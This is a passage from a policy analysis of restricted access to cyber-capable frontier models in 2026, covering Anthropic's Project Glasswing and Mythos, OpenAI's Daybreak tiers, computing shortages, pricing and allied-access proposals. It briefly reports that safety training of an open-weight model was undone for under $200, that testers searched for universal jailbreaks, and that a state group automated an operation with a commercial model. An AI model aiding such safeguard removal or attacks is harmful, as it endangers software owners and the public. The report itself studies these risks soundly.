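Apart from both forecasts about what will happen, some people argue that developers should not sell some capabilities to everyone at once, even if they have spare chips and no government order requires them to limit access. They mostly worry that an advanced model might find and exploit software flaws or help somebody make a biological weapon, and have little concern about ordinary office work.

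### Reasons for limits

Giving defenders a new bug-finding model first helps because a software flaw is most dangerous when attackers can find it and its owner hasn't yet fixed it. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025), published about ten months before Mythos Preview, calls this strategy differential access and proposes tighter limits for riskier tools. Developers would promote weak hacking tools widely and manage access to stronger ones with identity checks. They would limit the most dangerous tools to a few defenders or, in the extreme case, to themselves and governments. The paper generally favors giving some defenders even these tools, because attackers may steal the model, build their own or make do with an open-weight one.

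Project Glasswing follows this reasoning. According to Anthropic, Mythos Preview found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. It found another in FFmpeg, widely used video software, in a line of code that automated tools had run five million times. In *Expanding Project Glasswing* (June 2026), Anthropic expected many other companies to have models this good within 6 to 12 months, possibly without safeguards against misuse, which gave defenders roughly that long to prepare.

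How long a head start should last depends on the danger. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Helen Toner calls the gap between the first dangerous model and widely available equivalents an "adaptation buffer", and wants society to use it to prepare. She opposes trying to keep a capability from criminals indefinitely. A capability that needed a world-class computing cluster can often run on a gaming chip a couple of years later, so a permanent ban would have to cover more and more people and machines and would work less and less well.

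Leicht and Phillips-Robins (2026) suggest in *The Next Mythos Moments* that defenders might have needed only a few weeks to deal with Mythos, because the owners of important software can patch it quickly. Vaccines and stockpiles of protective equipment take far longer. The argument for limiting access to give defenders time is therefore strongest for hacking. For biology, a useful delay may have to be longer than anyone can enforce.

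Supporters also point out that a few attackers can harm a great many people. Anthropic estimates that, for most of the partners it added in June, a major attack on their software could affect more than 100 million people. When so many people could be harmed, it can make sense to withhold a capability from thousands of honest customers to stop one dishonest one. But a restriction can reduce legitimate use more than misuse, a problem that Anderljung and Hazell (2023), in *Protecting Society from AI Misuse*, call the Misuse-Use Tradeoff. For instance, OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 2 refused to draw Joe Biden announcing his campaign in a funny hat. Anderljung and Hazell would restrict capabilities only when the possible harm is high, other measures fall short and there is a way to target the restriction.

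The remaining reason to limit access is that it lets developers supervise their models. Toh and Jain (2026) note in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* that once others have downloaded a model's weights, its developer can no longer watch for abuse, ban a customer or update the safeguards. In one experiment they cite, researchers undid the safety training of Llama 2-Chat 70B, an open-weight model, with less than $200 of computing.

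When someone uses a hosted model for hacking, the model may be the last point at which anyone can supervise them, since much of what follows can happen on their own machines. Chemical and biological weapons can also be controlled at a later point, because an attacker still needs materials. Anderljung and Hazell observe that export controls on chemical weapons mostly restrict the chemicals rather than information about them.

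### Who should decide

Supporters of limits disagree about who should set them. One camp would leave the decision to developers and security agencies. A developer knows its own model best and can hold back a release the same day, while an agency may know of threats that it can't describe in public. Anthropic chose its Glasswing partners itself, decided on the November pause alone, and will judge when its misuse classifiers meet the standard it set. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained that the classifiers were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require", as quoted in CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026).

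OpenAI wants to use objective criteria and identity checks to give legitimate users of all sizes access to its cyber defence tools, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers*. Its plan rejects both unrestricted release and limiting the strongest tools to a few selected organisations, according to TechInformed's *OpenAI expands cyber AI access for vetted defenders*. This approach is fairer to small firms, but OpenAI still decides who qualifies.

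The other camp accepts limits but wants published criteria, a right of appeal and protection for allies. Toh and Jain propose that independent bodies, such as national AI safety institutes, define the tiers of access. They argue that developers can assign tiers quickly but nobody checks the result, and that thresholds written into law are authoritative but slow and coarse.

Leicht and Phillips-Robins are wary of leaving the job to security agencies, which prefer secrecy and have little experience regulating domestic business. A company's chances might then depend on its relations with the White House. Executives might also hesitate to report a dangerous capability if no law required it and the likely response was an arbitrary ban. Leicht and Phillips-Robins would start with voluntary reviews at CAISI, the government's centre for AI standards, and standardise the process from there.

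Anthropic partly agrees with both sides. In June, Amodei argued in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that qualified third parties should test the most powerful models and that the government should be able to block unsafe ones. He would confine this power to four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control of AI systems, and automated research that could accelerate the other three. He also wants protection against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions. Ortutay (2026) reported in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* that Amodei called for mandatory testing again in November. These proposals would constrain the government's power over developers, but they contain much less about customers whom a developer has turned down.

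### Fragmentation, exclusion and capture

Louise Marie Hurel made the fullest case for published rules in RUSI's commentary, which appeared shortly after the June order. She accepts that security matters and sees reasonable arguments for tiers. But she objects that a small group now decides access as a matter of national security, without the debate and oversight of ordinary politics. She wants to know who sets the tiers, by what published criteria, and what recourse people have if they are denied access. She expects three bad consequences if nobody answers these questions.

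The first problem is fragmentation, as every developer and government is inventing its own terms of access. Some security researchers in the developers' programmes don't understand what kind of access they have or how far they may test a model. Outside evaluators have no agreed definition of adequate access, and the EU's Code of Practice asks for "appropriate access" without defining it.

Hurel mainly compares the United States with the European Union. Articles 91 and 92 of the EU AI Act let the EU's AI Office request documents and evaluate general-purpose models, either itself or through independent experts. Those powers are public. The June executive order, by contrast, has agencies set the threshold for a "covered frontier model" through a classified process, according to the Internet Governance Project's *Anthropic tries to revive the AI pause* (2026).

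The comparison shows that a government can inspect powerful models under published rules, but it covers only the regulator's access. Neither article governs which customers may buy a model, and neither would give a Milanese bank a right to appeal if Anthropic turned it away. RUSI adds that developers are reluctant to open their models to the AI Office precisely because it is a regulator, so a published power does not guarantee that they will cooperate.

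Hurel uses "exclusion" to mean that gatekeeping leaves out every country except the United States. Some of these countries are already looking for alternatives. A group of British companies that includes BAE Systems and Thales UK has announced plans for a "fully sovereign" frontier model, and Singapore's national AI programme builds on Alibaba's open-weight Qwen. Hurel doubts that such projects will bring full independence, but she expects American restrictions to encourage more of them.

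She considers capture the most serious consequence for the developers. Without a common standard, each company negotiates with Washington alone. A company that wants government contracts, or that the Pentagon has just labelled a supply-chain risk, would find it hard to refuse a request for voluntary access. If there were a shared standard, the company could cite it as a reason to refuse. That might help against informal pressure, but the June order was legally binding, so no industry standard would have let Anthropic ignore it.

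Hurel concedes that standards bodies often move more slowly than security policy, so she would start with only a common vocabulary for levels of access and published criteria for what triggers a review and what makes someone a trusted partner. Formal standards could follow. She would also apply old rules of information security, such as giving each user only the access a task requires and only for as long as the task takes. On that basis, she asks whether a government review needs thirty days or whether this was "simply the period that proved negotiable".

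### A framework for allies

Chicago Policy Review's essay on export-grade intelligence follows its forecast with a proposal that Washington agree on a framework for allied access before improvised interventions become a hierarchy that no ally helped to design. Allies would need to know what determines the level of capability they get, when Washington can restrict it, and what protects them from losing it abruptly.

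The framework would also specify when security concerns can change an otherwise commercial release, and would treat access to a hosted model differently from a transfer of weights. That distinction could help allies, because Washington can be more generous with hosted access, which it can revoke. In return, countries with higher-tier access would commit to common cybersecurity standards, report incidents, control who uses the models and limit onward transfer.

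The essay proposes keeping revocation as an emergency safeguard rather than a routine means of pressure. This is sensible but leaves a large gap, since the officials behind the June order could have claimed an emergency too. To protect a hospital in Lyon, the framework would have to specify who declares an emergency, what evidence they must show, and how long a suspension can last before somebody reviews it. Even then, a future administration might abandon the agreement, though doing so would do some damage to its reputation.

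### Objections

Limits tend to favour companies that are already large. A security start-up outside Glasswing has to compete with CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, which were in it from the start. The usual reply is that big suppliers protect many other organisations, and *Asymmetry by Design* suggests giving priority to defenders whose work benefits others. This is a good security reason for choosing big suppliers, but choosing them also gives them a commercial advantage.

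OpenAI's approach spreads the benefit further. TechInformed reports that OpenAI said in April it was extending its programme to thousands of individual defenders and hundreds of teams, and that its plan mentions trusted intermediaries such as managed security providers. Developers could also allow early users to repair software with the model but not to build new products, though they would have to enforce that distinction.

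A broader worry is that limits slow useful adoption. Kapoor and Narayanan raise it in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI risks require extraordinary government intervention*, citing the US government's attempt to restrict encryption software. Officials imposed export controls and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer. Courts and later administrations undid the restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping. Kapoor and Narayanan add that automated bug-finding tools have outperformed unaided humans for years while remaining free to everyone, and that defenders benefited from these tools because they had deeper access to their own systems.

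The best reply is to keep limits short and narrow. Kapoor and Narayanan themselves accept that restricting advanced systems might help in the short run, and that testing before release could give defenders time. But they fear that a government seeking lasting control would have to restrict open-weight models and ordinary API access too, and that its powers would keep growing. Toner shares much of this fear, so the main disagreement is over whether governments that start with a short delay will stop there.

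In biology, restrictions may hinder honest users more. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) warns that broadly suppressing dual-use capabilities could impede medicine and defensive research, and recommends access for verified users and purposes. *BioTIER* (2026), which tests whether models refuse hazardous biological requests, likewise proposes opening some restricted material to verified scientists under institutional oversight, but notes that nobody has yet systematically deployed the necessary verification for AI. Until that verification is in place, stricter filters will also block some legitimate researchers.

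RUSI warns that excitement about frontier models can distract from basic security problems such as weak passwords, phishing and unchecked software suppliers. According to Anthropic, a Chinese state-sponsored group used a commercially available model and custom software in late 2025 to automate most of an operation against about thirty targets. Attackers evidently don't have to wait for the most restricted models. But this is an argument about priorities, and it doesn't show that releasing Mythos Preview to everyone would have made anybody safer. Toner's plan for the adaptation buffer includes training infrastructure operators and preparing to recover from attacks, and a delay has little benefit if none of that work gets done.

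Allies may also go to other suppliers. The International Center for Law & Economics' *You can't export control the future* argues that relying too much on nonproliferation could weaken both American security and American firms. The allied-access framework is meant to address this, and Chicago Policy Review adds that Europe would be even more dependent if it turned to China. That may persuade Germany, but it offers much less to a country that expects a low tier whatever it signs.

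### What would count as success

People who want published rules can get them even if not everybody gets every model on the first day. Each delay would have a stated reason and an end date, and defenders would repair the worst flaws before it ended. A foreign hospital would wait no longer than an American one with the same needs. Applicants could find out why a developer refused them and challenge the decision. Allies would get notice before their access was withdrawn, except in a real emergency.

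Anthropic shares some of these aims. It hopes to release Mythos-level capabilities generally once its safeguards are good enough, and to secure "a permanent advantage for defenders". It also thinks that hundreds of thousands of organisations and individuals will probably need the most advanced cyber tools. By that estimate, a programme that stayed at the roughly 200 partners it had in June would be far too small.

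Suppose a developer gives a new model to defenders in thirty countries and puts it on general sale eight weeks later. Leicht could cite the wait as evidence for his queue, and believers in broad access could reply that everyone had the model within two months. Supporters of published rules would want to know whether the thirty countries qualified under published criteria, and how many of the flaws were still open when the public got the model.

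## Is there enough computing power to serve everyone?

Forecasts of scarce access and of broad access both depend largely on whether the supply of computing power will catch up with demand. A developer with idle chips has good reason to sell to new customers abroad, but when chips run short it has to decide whose requests to slow down. At Anthropic, at least, supply fell short of demand for much of 2026.

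### The cost of one more user

A hosted model requires new computation for every token it reads or writes, whereas Microsoft can sell another copy of Word with almost no extra computing. The chips run each token through the model's parameters and keep a record of the conversation in fast memory. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, explains that long coding sessions strain this memory, so operators have to move part of the record to slower memory or solid-state drives.

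A developer pays to train a model once, however many customers use it. *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, discusses Toby Ord's argument that the cost per use will be a lasting burden. Much recent progress comes from reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and the training strengthens whatever worked. Ord thinks this helps mainly by teaching the model to make good use of much longer outputs. If so, customers pay for the new abilities every time they use them.

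The number of chips a developer needs is a simple division:

chips needed = (users × tokens per user per day) ÷ tokens one chip serves per day

Suppose one million people each use one million tokens a day, and one chip serves 1,000 tokens a second. A day has 86,400 seconds, so each chip serves 86.4 million tokens a day. The users need a trillion tokens a day, which takes about 11,600 chips running at full load all day. More chips would be needed in practice because people work at similar hours. If traffic at the busiest time is twice the average and nobody is willing to wait, the developer needs twice as many chips.

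The weakest assumption is that each chip produces 1,000 tokens a second. American developers don't publish this figure for their frontier models, and it varies with the size of the model, the length of the conversation and the speed that users expect. Artificial Analysis, which tests AI models and hardware, avoids a single figure for this reason. Its benchmark replays real coding sessions and counts how many AI agents a system can support per megawatt of power while each runs at an acceptable speed. The example would require about 116,000 chips at 100 tokens a second per chip, or about 1,200 at 10,000 tokens a second.

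Colossus 1, a data centre in Memphis that Anthropic began renting in May, is one of the largest in the world, with over 220,000 Nvidia chips. If each chip handled 1,000 tokens a second, they could serve roughly 19 million people using a million tokens a day each. Anthropic has about 40 million small customers. Most presumably use far less, since a few questions to a chatbot take only thousands of tokens. But if half of them started giving Claude long tasks to do on its own, they could use all of Colossus 1's capacity.

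They would also have to pay much more. CloudZero, which sells software for tracking cloud costs, lists Anthropic's Fable 5.1 at $10 per million tokens read and $50 per million written. At those prices, a million tokens a day, nine-tenths of them read, would cost $14 a day before any discounts. The average small customer brings in about $230 a year, which would cover a little over two weeks of that use.

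### Cheaper AI and dearer frontier models

Optimists point out that AI gets cheaper very quickly, and Leicht replies that the best AI doesn't. The evidence mostly supports both claims. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) calculates the cost of running models on three standard tests, in science, mathematics and software engineering, between April 2024 and November 2025. It multiplies the number of tokens each model used by the lowest available price per token. The cost of reaching a given score fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year, while the cost of running the frontier models of the day rose by a factor of 3 to 18 a year, because newer models were bigger and reasoned for longer.

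The software result is the least certain because it rests on 21 prices for 19 models. The science test has much more data, and about half of the measured progress on it came with higher spending per run. The price of reaching the lowest range of science scores fell only 1.7-fold a year, but the price of reaching the highest range fell 31-fold, which is encouraging for anyone who can wait a year for today's best performance.

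*Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) reports much slower declines. The price per token halves every 1.1 years for cheap models (a factor of about 1.9 a year) and every 1.55 years for mid-priced ones (about 1.6). The two findings are compatible because Du tracks price tiers, and a cheap model today can do far more than a cheap model two years ago.

OpenAI's summer releases show both trends. In July, the job described earlier, in which a model reads two million tokens and writes 200,000, cost $16 on GPT-5.6 Sol, then OpenAI's flagship. On 22 September OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol, a mid-priced model that beats its predecessor on benchmarks and costs $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens (Franzen, 2026, *OpenAI releases GPT-6 Sol and Luna models*). The same job cost $6 on GPT-6 Sol and $30 on GPT-6 Astra, which was by then OpenAI's best model.

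Epoch AI answers Ord in a similar way. At the fastest rate of decline it considers plausible, a task that takes $50,000 of computing when a model can first do it might cost $5,000 a year later and $500 after two years. Epoch AI adds that the decline may slow, because very small models may never acquire strong general skills and heavily distilled ones tend to be brittle.

The table below shows launch prices, in dollars per million tokens, for some of the top models of the past two years. The last column shows the cost of the same job on each model. Prices for the older models come from Machine Brief (2026) for GPT-4.5, *AI API Pricing June 2026* (2026) for Claude Opus 4, AI Model Matrix's *GPT-5.2*, and gentic.news' *OpenAI GPT-5.5 Pricing Doubles to $5/$30 per 1M Tokens*. Prices for the two Astra models come from OpenAI's official price list, *Flagship models*.

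| Model | Launch | Tokens read | Tokens written | Example job |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | $75 | $150 | $180 |
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | $15 | $75 | $45 |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | $1.75 | $14 | $6.30 |
| Claude Mythos Preview (invitation only) | April 2026 | $25 | $125 | $75 |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | $5 | $30 | $16 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | $5 | $30 | $16 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | $10 | $50 | $30 |
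| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | $8 | $40 | $24 |

List prices don't support Leicht's claim in May that frontier capabilities had "grown more expensive month-to-month for years". The per-token price of OpenAI's main models fell sharply during 2025, rose almost fivefold between GPT-5.2 and GPT-6 Astra, and then fell 20% with GPT-6.2 Astra. The cost of a finished task supports his claim better, since newer models often write far more tokens to complete one. GPT-6.2 Astra may be cheaper by this measure too. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* says that it gets better results on demanding tasks with fewer output tokens. If so, the saving per task is more than 20%.

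Lower prices don't prove that the shortage is over. The three largest AI companies all moved toward lower prices within weeks of one another this summer, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Stop Competing on Smarts and Start Competing on Price*, but competition can push down the price of a token even when chips are scarce. A company can also cut prices while limiting how many tokens each subscriber gets.

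### Signs of rationing

The clearest case of a shortage is Anthropic's in the spring. On 6 May, Amodei said that the company had planned for tenfold growth and had seen something like eightyfold growth in revenue and usage, according to The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse*. By then Anthropic had lowered subscribers' peak-hour limits on Claude Code, its programming tool. *The Pulse* raises the possibility that the shortage may also explain some other unpopular changes, including a period when Claude Code performed worse, its removal from cheap plans and a number of bans on corporate accounts. This is speculation, and a company can have other reasons to ban an account.

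To get more computing power, Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, a data centre built by Elon Musk's xAI. Fortune (2026) pointed out that this made Anthropic partly reliant on a rival. Anthropic's *Higher usage limits for Claude and a compute deal with SpaceX* announced the deal along with changes that took effect the same day. Anthropic doubled Claude Code's five-hour limits on most paid plans, ended the peak-hour reductions and raised the API limits for its Opus models. The timing is strong evidence that a lack of chips had caused the limits. If Anthropic had set them mainly to prevent misuse or to sell more expensive plans, a new data centre would have been no reason to relax them.

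Users could put no more than half of their weekly allowance toward Fable 5, which suggests that the shortage continued into July. Android Authority noted that the plan to charge separately for the model was Anthropic's own decision, unlike the June shutdown.

OpenAI has more computing power than Anthropic and does much of its rationing by price. For GPT-6.2 Astra, customers pay half the standard rate if they can wait for their requests to be processed in batches. Fast mode, which OpenAI called priority processing until July, costs double the standard rate. Ultrafast costs three times the standard rate until the end of February 2027 and six times from March, which will be twelve times the batch rate. Part of the price difference reflects real costs, since a chip can serve many people slowly or a few people quickly. Such tiers would make sense even with plenty of chips, so they are weaker evidence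 of a shortage than Anthropic's caps.

Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic almost certainly had much less computing power than OpenAI in 2025, which probably explains much of the difference between them. The shortage extended beyond Anthropic. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reported in April that the biggest cloud companies expected to spend nearly $700 billion on AI in 2026 and that even this would not buy enough computing power to meet demand.

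Memory chips are scarce as well, and every AI server needs a lot of them. The market research firm IDC estimates that AI takes about half of the available memory capacity. The shortage could delay new AI capacity even where buildings and electricity are ready.

### How fast supply is growing

The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026). The capacity to serve users has grown faster. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* estimates how much work the world's chips can do for AI agents, accounting for memory and the links between chips as well as raw computing power. This measure rose 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing power rose 2.6-fold.

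Anthropic's sales have grown much faster than this 4.6-fold increase, which would be ample for almost any other industry. Its spending on computing power is growing about fourfold a year and OpenAI's about threefold, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, so both companies are expanding faster than the supply of new chips. They can do this for a while because most of the world's AI computing power probably doesn't go to frontier AI, as Epoch AI also finds. A developer can rent chips that somebody else was using for another purpose, as Anthropic did in Memphis. But as the frontier developers' share rises, less is left to take over, and eventually they can grow only as fast as total supply.

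A lot of new capacity is due soon. Anthropic's agreement with Amazon covers up to 5 gigawatts. Nearly one gigawatt of that, about three times the power of Colossus 1, is due by the end of 2026. Another 5 gigawatts from Google and the chip designer Broadcom will start to come online in 2027. According to Epoch AI's figures, Meta expects to have a site with more than twice the computing power of the largest existing data centre by January 2028. A gigawatt-scale data centre takes about two years to build, so companies committed to most of the sites opening in 2027 before they knew how quickly demand would rise in 2026. Most of the sites they ordered in response to this year's shortage will open in 2028.

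Money could run out before then. In June, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* projected that the combined capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter of 2026. After that, they would have to borrow or spend their savings to keep building at the same rate. Anthropic needs its sales to keep growing to pay for the computing power it has already ordered.

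The effect of a financial crisis on access would depend on its cause. If lenders lost confidence while customers still wanted more tokens, builders would cancel sites and the shortage would last longer. If customers stopped buying, AI developers would have idle chips and large bills, and a small foreign firm might get better terms than before. A site due to open in early 2027 is fairly safe in either case, because its builder has already spent most of the money.

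Whether there is enough computing power also depends on which models people want to use. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, summarises an Epoch AI estimate that the world could soon have nearly 2 billion AI agents. This is an upper bound that assumes the agents run on cheap models. The number would be much smaller if they ran on frontier models. There may therefore soon be enough hardware for broad access to fairly good AI, but the newest models may still be scarce each time a developer releases one.

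### Who gets served first

When Anthropic ran short of computing power in the spring, individual subscribers were affected first. The peak-hour reductions that it ended in May had applied to Claude Code on its Pro and Max accounts, which are plans for individuals. Disappointing a subscriber on a flat monthly fee costs Anthropic less than disappointing a large customer. Large customers bring in most of its revenue, and a bank that can't use Claude in the morning may move its work to OpenAI the same day.

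An AI developer's own researchers compete with its customers for chips. Anthropic trains and runs Claude on the same three kinds of hardware, so it can in principle move capacity between research and customers. At OpenAI, researchers' use of coding agents, valued at API prices, was doubling roughly every month in early October, according to Epoch AI's data. That rate can't last, since it would mean a 4,000-fold increase in a year, but even three more doublings would multiply use by eight. A company that expects AI to speed up its research may value an hour of computing more than any customer would pay for it. Leicht presents the competition mainly as one between American and foreign buyers, and he may underrate the competition from research. If research took most of the new capacity, American customers would have to wait along with foreign ones.

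There is little sign so far that nationality decides who waits when chips are short. Anthropic set its caps by subscription plan and OpenAI sets its speed tiers by price, and neither announced tighter limits for foreigners. Geography has a less direct effect. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, leaving about 18% for every other country. Most foreign customers can use a data centre in Virginia, but a German hospital that must keep its data in Europe has to share a much smaller pool.

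OpenAI charges 10% more on its newer models for processing data in a chosen region. It adds the same 10% for endpoints that meet the US government's cloud security standard, so the surcharge does not single out foreign customers. Anthropic says its deal with Amazon includes more inference capacity in Asia and Europe. Some governments hope to host inference data centres in return for guaranteed access.

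### First refusal, from chips to tokens

The US government could still decide to put Americans first. It has come closest with the GAIN AI Act, which Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, sponsored in 2025. The bill would have required companies seeking a licence to export advanced AI chips to certify that they had offered them to American buyers first and had no backlog of American orders, according to Baker Botts' *“America First” for AI Chips*. The Senate's version covered exports to about two dozen "countries of concern", including China, according to Brookings. But when the bill first appeared, Tom's Hardware reported that it would also put American buyers ahead of buyers in allied countries such as the United Kingdom.

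Supporters and opponents of the GAIN AI Act disagreed about whether there was a shortage. In August 2025, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told investors of a "buzz" that everything was sold out. According to Transformer's *What the GAIN AI Act could mean for chip exports*, Nvidia later distinguished between buying chips and renting them in the cloud. Most firms that use AI never buy a chip, so they may have to wait for rented capacity even while Nvidia still has chips to sell.

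The Senate passed the act in October 2025 as part of its annual defence bill, but the House version didn't contain it. Nextgov/FCW's *Bill prioritizing American customers for AI chips not expected to make it* (2025) reported that negotiators had largely given up on it by December. It never became law, but part of the idea survives. Office of Senator Jim Banks' *Banks Secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026) says the administration put the act's core principles into a January 2026 rule on exports of Nvidia's H200 chip. The AI OVERWATCH Act, which Banks got into the Senate's next defence bill in July, would require the Commerce Department to certify that exports of less advanced AI chips will not undermine American supply. Both measures target adversaries, and neither gives American companies priority over French ones.

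Extending first refusal from chips to tokens, which Leicht suggests could happen, would therefore require two large changes. Washington would have to apply the principle to a service that companies sell continuously, and apply it against allies. The June order shows that the government can restrict foreigners' use of a model, so the first change is possible. But copying the GAIN rules directly would be absurd. Many American Claude subscribers would use more if their plans allowed it. If that counted as a backlog, Anthropic could not sell to anyone abroad and would lose about a third of its revenue, while some Americans would get larger weekly allowances.

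A milder rule is easier to imagine. The government could ask developers to serve American accounts first at peak hours, or to reserve part of each new model's capacity for American firms during its first weeks on sale. Foreign customers would keep their access, but with slower responses and lower limits. Even this would conflict with the administration's programme to promote American AI abroad, since a ministry choosing between Claude and a Chinese model would have to consider how well Claude works at peak hours. Such a rule seems unlikely while developers are managing the shortage with prices and caps. It would become much more likely if large American companies started to run into limits themselves, because they have lobbyists who could press for it.

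### What to watch in 2027

Anthropic's usage limits will be the best early evidence of whether supply is catching up with demand. The company relaxed them on the day it announced Colossus 1, and it should soon have about three times as much new power from Amazon. If it then drops the 50% cap on its best model and spends less on short-term computing, supply is catching up. If the caps stay and new models arrive with waiting lists, either demand has grown even faster or the chips are being used for research. Anthropic's accounts might help show which, because more paid use would raise revenue.

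Ultrafast is due to double in price in March, according to OpenAI's price list. That will be another test of whether OpenAI has enough computing power, because a company with spare capacity would be tempted to extend the discount.

Neither test shows whether foreigners are worse off than Americans. To find out, somebody would have to compare limits, response times and waiting lists for the same plan in different countries, before and after the new data centres open. If a subscriber in Warsaw gets the same allowance as one in Chicago and both run short of tokens, the shortage is reducing access without favouring either country.

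## Are limits on cyber-capable models temporary?

Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from general sale in April 2026 because the model could be used to attack software, so more data centres would not have led to its release. The model had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. In the Linux kernel, the core of the system that runs most of the world's servers, it combined several flaws into an attack that would give an ordinary user complete control of a machine. The flaws Anthropic described publicly already had fixes, but many others did not.

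Project Glasswing was meant to give defenders time to repair software flaws. If that is the only purpose of the limits, they should end when the repairs are done, but releases since April suggest that some may last longer. New models now reach the public quickly, often on the same day they reach approved users, but the versions with the fewest limits on hacking have never gone on general sale.

### Who got Mythos Preview

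Some partners had been using the model for several weeks before Anthropic announced it on 7 April. The 11 outside launch partners were all American. Anthropic set aside up to $100 million in free use for them and the other participants.

By early May, no company outside the United States had publicly joined, according to the think tank ORF Middle East. Germany's central bank called for European access. India's finance minister held an emergency meeting about Mythos with the country's central bank and its payments operator. A Singaporean minister told parliament that his government had no direct access, and that people should not assume it would always get new frontier models early. The Swiss financial regulator instead worried that uncontrolled availability of such models would be a "systemic risk".

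Within weeks of the launch, the White House blocked Anthropic's plan to expand access from about 50 organisations to 120, citing national security and the availability of compute, according to ORF Middle East. On 2 June, Anthropic added about 150 organisations, many of them in power, water, healthcare and communications. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that NATO and the European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, were among those that received access.

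Applicants still had no formal way to request access. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reported a week later that organisations had spent two months lobbying Anthropic, which was planning an application scheme but gave no date for it. Security teams could first apply for a Mythos model on 6 October, six months after the launch, under the expanded Cyber Verification Program. Existing Glasswing members moved into Specialized Access, one of the program's three tiers.

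### OpenAI's Daybreak

OpenAI took the reverse order, putting GPT-5.5 on general sale in late April with stricter automated safeguards than before. Its *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) then announced a limited preview of a more permissive version for defenders on 7 May.

The ordinary GPT-5.5 was already good at hacking. According to ORF Middle East, it was the second model, after Mythos, to complete a simulated attack on a corporate network in tests by the UK's AI Security Institute. One test can't show that the two models were equally dangerous. But OpenAI was willing to sell a model with some of the same skills if it had a filter, which suggests that Anthropic's decision to withhold Mythos Preview depended partly on how much it trusted its own safeguards.

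OpenAI launched its Daybreak initiative in May with three tiers: ordinary GPT-5.5, GPT-5.5 with looser rules for verified defenders, and GPT-5.5-Cyber. CyberScoop's *Daybreak is OpenAI’s answer to the AI arms race in cybersecurity* called it more open than Anthropic's programme but still carefully restricted. In August, OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) announced that two access tiers, Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red, would replace the original three, and introduced GPT-5.6-Cyber.

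Blue is the starting point for most corporate security teams and lets them use general models such as GPT-5.6 Sol to look for flaws, analyse malicious software and check that a patch works. Red covers riskier work, including penetration testing, in which a team attacks a system with its owner's permission. It is open only to "trusted customer partners", according to UC Today's *OpenAI Expands Daybreak With GPT-5.6-Cyber as Autonomous Threats Grow*. When reviewing applications, OpenAI considers the applicant's identity, the intended use, the risk and how much the applicant could strengthen everyone else's security. The last factor favours companies whose software many others rely on, much as Glasswing did.

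### One model, two sets of rules

On 9 June, Anthropic adopted a similar arrangement, selling one underlying model as both Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) noted that less than three months earlier, the company had thought no existing safeguards were sufficient for such a model.

Fable's classifiers cover cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and distillation, and send flagged requests to an older model. Anthropic said at launch that this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions, and that in the rest Fable 5 performed about as well as Mythos 5. The public version was therefore hardly restricted for an accountant or a novelist, though a security researcher might trigger the filter often.

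Outside testers spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, a method that reliably gets past the safeguards, and found none. The UK's AI Security Institute made some progress toward one in a short test. Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to rule such methods out, so it tries to make them require enough time and resources that it can catch people before they do much harm. The classifier it added before Fable 5 returned in July stopped the technique that prompted the June order in over 99% of cases, according to *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026).

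A week before it launched Fable 5, Anthropic wrote that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had safeguards good enough for a general release of Mythos-level capabilities. That statement is easier to reconcile with the launch if the problem was precision. The June safeguards were strong, but they worked by blocking a good deal of honest work too. Anthropic lacked a filter that could reliably tell defenders from attackers, and such a filter would have allowed a much fuller release.

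Anthropic has since narrowed the filter. Fable 5.1, released on 1 September, can be used to search source code for flaws, but still not to write attacks or carry out penetration tests. Anthropic says the filter intervenes about 60% less often per programming session than it did with Fable 5, according to the technology site tbreak. The security company Cycode, which joined the verification programme, says Anthropic won't unlock activities with almost no defensive purpose, such as writing ransomware, even for approved customers. The limits that could be temporary are therefore those on work that both attackers and defenders do.

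Anthropic also shares the results of Mythos without sharing the model. The company's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) describes how business customers can have Mythos 5 scan their own code through a product called Claude Security. The customer gets a list of flaws and suggested patches but can't give Mythos other instructions, and a person must approve every patch. Other security companies are building Mythos into their products in the same way. A hospital that buys one of these products may never need direct access to the model, which makes it easier for Anthropic to keep refusing access to those who do need it, such as a start-up that wants to build a competing product.

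### How long the public waited

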